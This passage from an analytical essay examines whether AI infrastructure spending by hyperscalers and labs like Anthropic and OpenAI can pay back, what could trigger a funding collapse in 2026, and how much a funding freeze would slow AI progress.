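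Buildings also last longer than chips. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres that it expects to use for seven to 40 years. If all four companies divided their spending this way and the buildings lasted 20 years, they would need about $235 billion a year with six-year servers, or $304 billion with four-year ones. Microsoft spends a larger share, about three quarters, on things that wear out or go out of date quickly, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*.

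The value of m could easily be too high. It looks reasonable for a cloud company, because AWS kept 39% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter, even after subtracting depreciation, which the payback sum counts separately. But a customer who buys from Anthropic also pays for Anthropic's researchers, sales staff and other costs, and slightly less than 60% of Anthropic's revenue went on compute in the third quarter. If every customer bought AI from a company like Anthropic, the cloud companies would keep about 35 cents of each dollar customers spent to pay for their equipment, and it would take about $480 billion of revenue to pay back one year's spending. The simple sum therefore has errors in both directions, and $283 billion is a sensible middle value.

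### How long does a chip stay useful?

Nvidia now releases a much better chip every year or two. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that technology companies were exaggerating their profits by pretending that their chips last longer than they do. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

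If the four companies spend 65% of $740 billion on servers and networks, depreciation on one year's purchases is $80 billion a year when spread over six years and $120 billion a year when spread over four. The choice of period changes reported profit by $40 billion a year, even though the equipment is the same. Companies have also estimated different lifespans for much the same equipment. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. Alphabet still uses six.

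A working chip is worth running only as long as customers will pay more for its output than the electricity, space and maintenance cost. That can be a long time when compute is scarce, because customers who can't get new chips will rent old ones. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term compute is good evidence of scarcity in 2026, and so is the claim by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it.

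A shortage of electricity has the opposite effect. If a data centre can't get more power, its owner may do better to replace working chips with new ones that produce several times as much from the same electricity.

A six-year chip life is therefore plausible, but it depends on present conditions continuing. If demand for AI fell short of investors' expectations, compute would become plentiful and customers would abandon the oldest chips first. Chips would then have shorter useful lives just when revenue was low, so a pessimistic scenario should assume both lower revenue and a four-year chip life.

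### The $600 billion and $650 billion questions

People still often cite two earlier estimates. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia started with Nvidia's expected data-centre sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled that to include buildings, power and other costs, since chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could keep half their revenue as gross profit, which meant they would need $600 billion in revenue a year. OpenAI, by far the largest AI developer at the time, had revenue of about $3.4 billion a year.

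Customers now spend about $200 billion a year, a third of Cahn's figure. But Nvidia's data-centre sales have reached $107.6 billion a quarter, so the same calculation now gives a requirement of about $1.7 trillion. In 2024 the requirement was more than 150 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and now it is about 16 times. Revenue has been catching up quickly, but the gap between it and the requirement has more than doubled in dollars.

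J.P. Morgan estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, for ever, to earn a 10% return on the AI investment it expected up to 2030. If customers' spending doubled every year from $200 billion, it would pass that level in the second half of 2028. But the estimate is less demanding than it sounds. At a 10% return, $650 billion a year for ever is worth $6.5 trillion today only if all of it is profit and no chips ever need replacing. If the revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and new equipment, it supports considerably less investment. The payback calculation gives a much higher figure because it includes replacement.

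### The case against, and for

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and harsh critic of the AI industry, argues that AI lacks the economics that made software companies rich. A software company can serve another customer for almost nothing, but an AI company has to pay for compute every time someone uses its product. The heaviest users of a fixed-price subscription may cost it more than they pay, so adding customers can increase its losses. In November 2025, Zitron published figures indicating that OpenAI spent $8.7 billion running its models on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of that year. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft implied revenue of at least $4.3 billion over the same period.

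OpenAI's latest results are consistent with his argument. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs, even excluding pay in shares, rose by $4.1 billion. Anthropic's results are much harder for him to explain, because no company could have achieved them if AI could never benefit from scale. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, its revenue was almost fifteen times as high as a year earlier, while those costs were four times as high.

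Competition strengthens Zitron's argument. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue compared with the second quarter, and that its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. This is the price war that Marcus predicted, though so far it is mild. Customers who pay by usage can also leave quickly. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half of its sales pass through cloud companies that compete with it.

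Jassy made the strongest argument for the spending when he presented Amazon's results in October. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. 鲍 reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that customers have already signed contracts for $578 billion of future services, though some of these contracts are with AI developers such as Anthropic, which still depend on investors. Jassy admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but said the opportunity would not last that long.

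We can test his forecast with the payback formula. AWS is spending at a rate of about $204 billion a year. Assuming a 10% annual return, equipment that lasts six years, and 60 cents left from each dollar of revenue, two years of that spending would require about $156 billion of extra yearly revenue. Two years of 40% growth would add $177 billion to AWS's present $184 billion, so the investment would pay for itself. If the equipment lasted only four years, Amazon would need $215 billion and would fall short. Amazon also plans to spend meaningfully more in 2027, which would increase the revenue it needs in either case. Even the optimists' forecast therefore leaves a fairly small margin for error.

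### Are the customers making money?

In the end the money has to come from customers, who could give up on AI as many gave up on expert systems. The most quoted evidence that they are giving up is the claim by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. The project's study, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), is based on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior managers at conferences in the first half of 2025.

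The researchers found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into full use with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so the 95% is not the failure rate of pilots. It combines the 15% of organisations whose pilots fell short with the 80% that never ran one, including those that had never looked at a tool.

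General-purpose chatbots did better in the same study. About 40% of organisations had deployed them, and at more than 90% of the companies surveyed, employees used their own AI tools for work. Interviews at 52 organisations are too few to give a precise percentage, and the researchers relied on what people told them rather than on company accounts. The study is decent evidence that firms struggled to build AI into their operations in early 2025, but poor evidence about late 2026, when models can finish far longer tasks.

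More recent surveys are less dramatic but in some ways more worrying. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, about the same share as the year before.

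Optimists can point out that three quarters of US businesses have yet to start using AI. The companies that do use it are also buying far more of it. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Customers who were already with Anthropic a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then, which suggests that they find the product useful.

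But they might do it for a while with a product they are still evaluating. McKinsey asked about any effect on profit, however small, and the answers hardly changed during a year in which AI companies' revenue grew several times over. Some benefits may be slow to appear in the accounts of businesses that use AI, or may go to those businesses' own customers as lower prices. Still, AI companies' customers would have to increase their AI spending more than eightfold by 2032 to justify continued investment at the 2026 rate, and most of them can't yet identify any profit from their current spending.

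## What could make AI funding collapse, and has it begun?

AI companies' customers may never increase their spending eightfold. If they don't, investors will lose money, but losses alone don't halve investment. Amazon could lose money on data centres for years and keep building them with profits from its other businesses. Funding would collapse only if trouble at one company cut off money to others.

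### How doubt becomes a collapse

The usual sequence has six steps:

1. Companies spend more on data centres than their operations bring in.
2. They borrow the difference or sell new shares.
3. Revenue grows more slowly than lenders expected, or old loans fall due and new ones cost more.
4. Lenders withdraw from the weakest companies, then from stronger ones that do business with them.
5. Those companies cancel or postpone orders for chips and buildings.
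6. Suppliers earn less and can no longer afford to invest in their customers, which puts more companies in the position of step 3.

A rise in interest rates can start this without any customer leaving. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for equipment, repays $2 billion a year and pays 9% interest, so it must pay $2.9 billion in the first year. If the equipment earns $3 billion after running costs, the company can just cover that. If it has to refinance at 16%, the payment rises to $3.6 billion, which it can't cover.

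Orders for computing equipment can also fall sharply while demand is still growing. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Suppose cloud companies own 100 units of compute, customers want 50% more, and a sixth of the equipment wears out each year. The companies have to buy about 67 units, 50 for growth and 17 as replacements. The next year they own 150 units. If demand then grows by only 5%, they need 7.5 units for growth and 25 as replacements, slightly less than half of what they bought the year before. A long queue of unserved customers, which Amazon says it has, would delay the drop in orders.

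### A dollar from Nvidia and back

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure.

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new Anthropic shares. Anthropic spends the dollar on Azure, and Microsoft records $1 of revenue. If Microsoft then spends that dollar on a data centre full of Nvidia chips, Nvidia records about 50 cents of revenue, because chips are roughly half the cost, and it still owns the shares. Together, Microsoft and Nvidia have reported about $1.50 of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. In practice, Microsoft buys many of the chips first, partly because Anthropic has promised to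 pay for Azure.

The sales are still real, because Anthropic uses the compute to serve paying customers. If those customers keep paying, Nvidia will have made an ordinary investment. But if Anthropic's growth disappointed investors, Nvidia would lose chip sales at the same time as its shares in Anthropic lost value.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic is also small, at less than a tenth of its data-centre sales in one quarter. Nvidia's guarantees are more worrying. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data-centre campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. That is almost as much as its data-centre sales in one quarter. Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI couldn't, and its chip sales would probably be falling at the same time.

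Other suppliers have made similar arrangements. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, has agreed to notes worth $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Rijo also notes that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money when it needed it most.

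### Who is borrowing

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, Minevich reports. Estimates vary widely depending on which debts count as AI-related, and Huxiu's is more than $680 billion for bonds alone. By the end of May, companies had issued $236 billion, an average of $47 billion a month. Morgan Stanley's projection implies about $48 billion a month for the rest of the year, so borrowing is high but not accelerating.

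Large technology companies can still raise money easily. In a single week in late October, SpaceX announced $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares (Ma 2026, *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*). Meta's plan is the most striking, because the sum is about two thirds of its capital expenditure for the year. Selling shares is safer for Meta than borrowing, since it never has to repay the buyers, but the company used to pay for its data centres out of its own profits.

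Lenders are much more wary of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and depend heavily on borrowed money. The yield on 2031 bonds from CoreWeave, one of the best-known neoclouds, passed 16% in October. Minevich cites a Reuters estimate that CoreWeave has a nearly 63% chance of defaulting within five years.

A simple calculation gives much the same answer. US government bonds yielded about 5%, so investors wanted an extra 11 percentage points a year for lending to CoreWeave. If they expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, an 18.3% chance of default each year (0.11 ÷ 0.6) would justify that extra yield. The chance of default within five years would then be 1 − (1 − 0.183)^5, or about 64%. The true chance is probably lower, because part of the extra yield pays investors for bearing risk, on top of covering their expected losses. Even so, the yield is alarmingly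 high for a company whose unsold capacity Nvidia has promised to buy until 2032.

Central banks and other official bodies had warned of this. In October 2025 the Bank of England said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, and the head of the International Monetary Fund compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. That December the Bank cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside finance. In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote that companies were shifting from paying for AI out of profits to borrowing for it, including more than $200 billion in loans from private credit funds.

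US share prices nevertheless reached new records in October 2026, a year after the first of these warnings. The warnings helped identify weaknesses in the financing but were no help in predicting when those weaknesses would matter.

### Contracts that can't be cancelled

Developers have to reserve compute years before they know how much they can sell. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

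At least $276.2 billion is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the terms:

| | Minimum payment | Period | Main ways out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay the difference if it spends less |
| **Amazon** | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
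| **Microsoft** | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or capacity it hasn't delivered |

These minimums make up 31% of Anthropic's commitments. The share it can't get out of is probably much higher, because by the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and leases are usually hard to break. Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that other companies finance the buildings based on Anthropic's promise to pay. If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, its landlords might not be able to repay their lenders.

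Some contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that either company can end it with ninety days' notice. Anthropic's firm obligation at any time is therefore less than $4 billion, although the contract is worth about $15 billion a year.

In June, Anthropic's customers were contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is 4% of what Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

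Anthropic is in no immediate danger. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed for the following year, and has since raised much more. Its commitments will be harder to meet from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when they average about $117 billion a year. If compute still took 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its present rate.

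Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he sees about a one-in-ten chance of doing worse. That is sensible if the company can estimate those odds, but nobody has much evidence for such an estimate because Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast and for so short a time.

OpenAI is harder to assess. In November 2025 it said it had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, but it is private and hasn't published accounts showing how much of that it could cancel. It also still needs investors' money to cover its current bills. If one of the two developers breaks a large contract, it will more likely be OpenAI.

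### Railways and telecoms

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the American telecom boom of the late 1990s both ended in a collapse of investment. The figures below for both are approximate.

| | Investment at its peak | Fall in share prices | Fall in construction spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **British railways** | £44 million in 1847, about 7% of national income | Two thirds, 1845 to 1850 | More than half in three years |
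| **US telecoms** | $120 billion in 2000, about 1% of national income | 78% for the Nasdaq index, March 2000 to October 2002 | More than half in three years |
| **AI, four hyperscalers** | $720–740 billion planned for 2026, slightly over 2% of US national income | 46% for Nvidia in seven weeks | None so far |

Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction kept growing for two more years. Investors had paid only a deposit on many shares, and railway companies could legally demand the rest as work progressed. Many investors therefore had to keep funding lines they no longer believed in. Companies never built about a third of the railways Parliament had authorised.

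Telecom spending fell sooner after share prices did, partly because so much of it depended on lenders. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans, much of it for buying Lucent's products. Winstar, a young telecom company, went bankrupt in April 2001 when Lucent stopped lending to it, and Lucent lost the customer and the money it had lent. Nvidia's purchase of Anthropic shares is safer than a loan in one respect, because Anthropic can't default on it. The guarantee for OpenAI's campus is much more like Lucent's loans.

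Like the railway investors' obligations, AI's long contracts could keep spending high for a year or two after investors lose confidence. It may not be clear until 2028 whether the autumn's fall in share prices has caused a collapse.

The hyperscalers are much richer than most telecom start-ups were. Omar Aguilar of Schwab Asset Management, an investment firm, says that giant companies with very strong finances account for 60% to 70% of capital spending (Burton, 2026, *AI bubble fears*). If he is right, halving total investment would require the giants to cut their spending by 17% to 29%, even if the weaker companies stopped spending altogether. He also worries about how many companies are starting to depend on debt.

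### Autumn 2026

The first crash was in China. By October 27, the STAR 50, an index of leading technology companies on the Shanghai stock exchange, had fallen 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to AsiaOne's *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The crash had no obvious trigger, though traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the US and other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Shares in the index still cost about 100 times the past year's earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the American Nasdaq exchange.

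In the US, the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, was then only 6% below the record it had set on October 6. Two days later, on October 29, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day in more than twenty years of trading. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) attributes the fall to disappointing advertising revenue and negative free cash flow. Borrowing had also become expensive. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5.30% earlier that month, its highest level since 2002.

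The Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Shares rose the next day, then fell sharply on November 5. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) attributes the fall to investors' worries that new Democratic governors would pause data-centre construction. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% in a day, leaving it nearly 12% below its record. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports falls of 9% for Nvidia and 17% for its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). The election may not have been the only cause, since EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) also mentions concern about high valuations. Shares recovered some of the loss on November 6.

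Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 for reasons unrelated to demand for its chips. A week later Anthropic sold its first shares to the public at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

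The sale grew after that first day because the banks running it used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic (2026) puts the total at $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven companies that sell computing or chips, or make parts for them, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic's suppliers therefore provided 22% of the money it raised, enough to cover more than a third of its computing commitments for the next year.

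Even without the suppliers' money, the record sale was large enough to be strong evidence that investors had not turned against AI as a whole. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that investors were less willing to invest in other companies, and that several technology companies cancelled their own share sales that autumn.

### Have companies cut their spending?

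Falling share prices count as a funding collapse only if yearly investment halves. By early December, none of the four biggest spenders had announced a large cut in investment. Microsoft said at the end of October that its capital spending would accelerate. Ma cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

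To cut annual spending to half their planned total for 2026, the four would have to average about $90 billion a quarter for a whole year, less than half of what they spent between July and September. Several boards would have to change their minds suddenly, and some have already signed contracts with builders and chip suppliers.

The projections still contain bad news for suppliers. If the five companies spend $1 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030, their spending will grow by about 25% in 2027 and then stop growing, and Nvidia's sales to them might do the same. Tim Nyland of Synergy Asset Management told Burton that growth in AI capital spending had already peaked in the third quarter of 2026, though he expects spending to keep rising, but more slowly.

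A few huge deals dominate the figures for investment in AI companies, which at first look much worse. Investment fell from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to Minevich, a drop of 57% in six months. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. If the second-quarter total includes that deal, all other companies raised about $88 billion that quarter, less than the third-quarter total. In November, Anthropic raised more than the whole industry had in the third quarter.

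A funding collapse has therefore not begun by the only definition that can be checked. But the first two steps towards one are well under way, with companies spending more than they earn and borrowing the difference. Lenders have become much more cautious about neoclouds, but not yet about the hyperscalers. Most of the spending plans date from October, before the worst of the selling. The companies usually report again in late January, and a cut to those plans then would be much more informative than another bad week for Nvidia's shares.

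### Could a slower boom last longer?

The market strategist Ed Yardeni thinks obstacles such as scarce capital, overloaded power grids and local opposition could prolong the boom. If money is harder to get, companies have to choose their projects more carefully and are less likely to build data centres nobody needs. Ma reports that Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, says slower construction would lower inflation and long-term interest rates. That would make the remaining projects cheaper to finance.

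A compute shortage would also help companies that already own AI chips, because those chips would be more likely to stay useful for the full six years assumed in the payback calculations.

The argument works well for Microsoft, which can slow down freely, but badly for companies that have already promised to pay. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and a neocloud that borrowed on the assumption of rapid growth has the same problem. A gentle slowdown could therefore strengthen the industry as a whole but bankrupt some companies. Whether it stays gentle depends on how much the stronger companies have guaranteed the obligations of weaker ones, and Nvidia has guaranteed a great deal.

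### Triggers unrelated to demand

AI investment could fall even if demand for AI keeps growing, because states could block new data centres. Texas and Georgia, two of the largest states that offer incentives for data centres, have elected governors who promised to stop new construction, according to Ortutay. Oxford Economics thinks a national pause is unlikely and expects state and local governments to have more influence. Companies can move projects to other states, so bans in two states would probably delay the boom rather than end it. But a developer that had already borrowed to build in Texas would have to keep paying interest on a site that earned nothing.

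A shortage of electricity has a similar effect. Chips lose value as better ones appear, even if nobody has switched them on. If $6 billion of servers last six years and spend the first year waiting for power, their owner loses about $1 billion worth of use. Late construction has helped some customers in the short term. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to pay Microsoft for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, so the cost of the delay falls on whoever paid for the chips.

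A crisis over Taiwan could do far more damage. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and a war or blockade could stop most shipments. Spending on AI equipment could then fall by half within a year because there was little to buy. Hyperscalers would still have plenty of cash, and anyone who already owned working chips could charge more for them. But Nvidia would have little to sell, and developers that had promised investors rapid growth would lack the chips to deliver it. Unlike a collapse in demand, this would be a chip shortage, which lower prices or cheaper loans would not fix.

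## How much would progress slow if funding fell?

If AI funding stopped growing, progress would probably continue at between a fifth and a little over half of its former pace. The range is wide because nobody knows how much improvements in algorithms depend on growing compute. A collapse that halved spending would delay progress further, but in most cases the end of funding growth would slow progress more than the cut itself.

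### Spending, chips and algorithms

Models improve because developers spend more on compute every year, chips do more work per dollar, and better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these roughly match the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed to pretrain a model to a fixed standard every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year.

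Slightly rounder figures make the effect of a freeze easy to calculate. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, chip performance per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. If training budgets stop growing, only chips and algorithms improve, and effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold. Ability seems to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so the fair comparison is between logarithms:

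ln(4.2) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 0.55

Progress would continue at about 55% of its former rate. If algorithms also improved at half their former rate, because researchers had less compute for experiments, their yearly gain would be √3, or about 1.7-fold. Overall progress would then continue at ln(1.4 × √3) ÷ ln(13.5), or about 34% of its former rate. Progress that used to take four years would take a little over seven years in the first case and almost twelve in the second. Epoch's own figures for compute and chips give nearly the same results, 55% and 35%.

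The calculation assumes that chips keep improving at the same rate, but they tend to improve in spurts. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A slump could slow the design of new chips, but it could also force Nvidia to cut its prices. Google gets about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar from its TPU v6e as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

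### Do better algorithms need more compute?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they do. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

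Most of the missing gains seem to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time, and transformers are the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs makes the first transformers 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. This switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of those gains would not have appeared without growing compute.

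Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate that, if compute had stayed fixed, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. That slowdown is close to the halving assumed above. But almost all of the remaining progress would have come from the transformer, so matching that pace during a future freeze might require another equally important invention.

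Researchers with little compute might also fail to recognise such an invention. When *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested algorithms on a small model, those that depend on large scale either made no difference or made the model slightly worse. A laboratory that could afford only small experiments might have rejected them.

There are good reasons to doubt that the dependence is this strong. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to training runs more than 100,000 times as large as their LSTM experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have developed algorithms for large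 training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed budget, they would have looked for algorithms that work well at a fixed size.

The threefold figure for algorithms is very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's post is a tenfold yearly gain from algorithms and data together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, a freeze in spending would leave 69% of the former pace, or 39% if algorithmic progress also halved. A freeze would therefore slow AI progress much less if algorithmic progress is faster, but only if that progress doesn't need more compute.

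Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they analyze 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. They warn that progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. In their data, the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

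The comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. It runs from Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, but OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 before Llama 2, and GPT-4.5 used only about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. The data also stop before most of the progress in reasoning models.

### A published estimate of the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate directly how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon. Their model of algorithmic progress is

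dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra compute helps. After a while, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, algorithms therefore also improve half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share training methods. The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. The fit was good, but the test covered only two families, and the line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute.

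They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

These dates now look too late. The best models reached a horizon of about a working week in late 2026, well ahead of even the trend without a slowdown. METR also found that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the strict link between compute and progress.

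The model is still useful as a pessimistic case. If spending froze in the worked example, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, and progress would fall to ln(1.4) ÷ ln(4.5), or 22% of its former rate. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version in which human researchers help improve algorithms. At the example's rates, progress in that version would continue at about a third of its former rate, but only if a laboratory with a frozen budget could keep expanding its staff 1.6-fold a year, the rate at which OpenAI's staff has grown.

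### A freeze, a halving and a failed laboratory

A funding collapse would slow progress more than a freeze, because developers would first have to make up the compute they had lost. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, so recovering from a halving would take ln(2) ÷ ln(4.2) years, or about six months. The table shows how many times the time horizon would double over four and a half years if spending halved once and then stayed flat. The baseline is the old pace of one doubling every seven months, which would give 7.7 doublings without any slowdown.

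| What happens to algorithms | Pace after a freeze | Extra delay from a halving | Doublings after a freeze | Doublings after a halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same progress as before** | 55% | 6 months | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| **Half the progress** | 34% | 9 months | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| **Progress depends wholly on compute** | 22% | 25 months | 1.7 | 0.9 |

In the stall that Hobbs and colleagues describe, there is one doubling over about the same period. Only the bottom right figure is low enough to count as a plateau, and even that would be 1.8 if the starting point were the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. A funding collapse could therefore cause a plateau only if algorithmic progress depended almost completely on compute and spending failed to recover for years.

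The failure of one leading laboratory would matter much less, provided it didn't cause others to fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 28% of the total for the five biggest frontier developers. If OpenAI had closed then and its chips had stood idle, the five developers' combined compute would have been set back by less than three months of growth at the example's rate.

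The chips probably wouldn't stand idle for long, because OpenAI rents nearly all of them and their owners would look for new tenants, most obviously OpenAI's rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a milder case, in which Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Rivals would also hire many of OpenAI's researchers, although projects would be interrupted and some unpublished knowledge would be lost.

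### What would survive a bust

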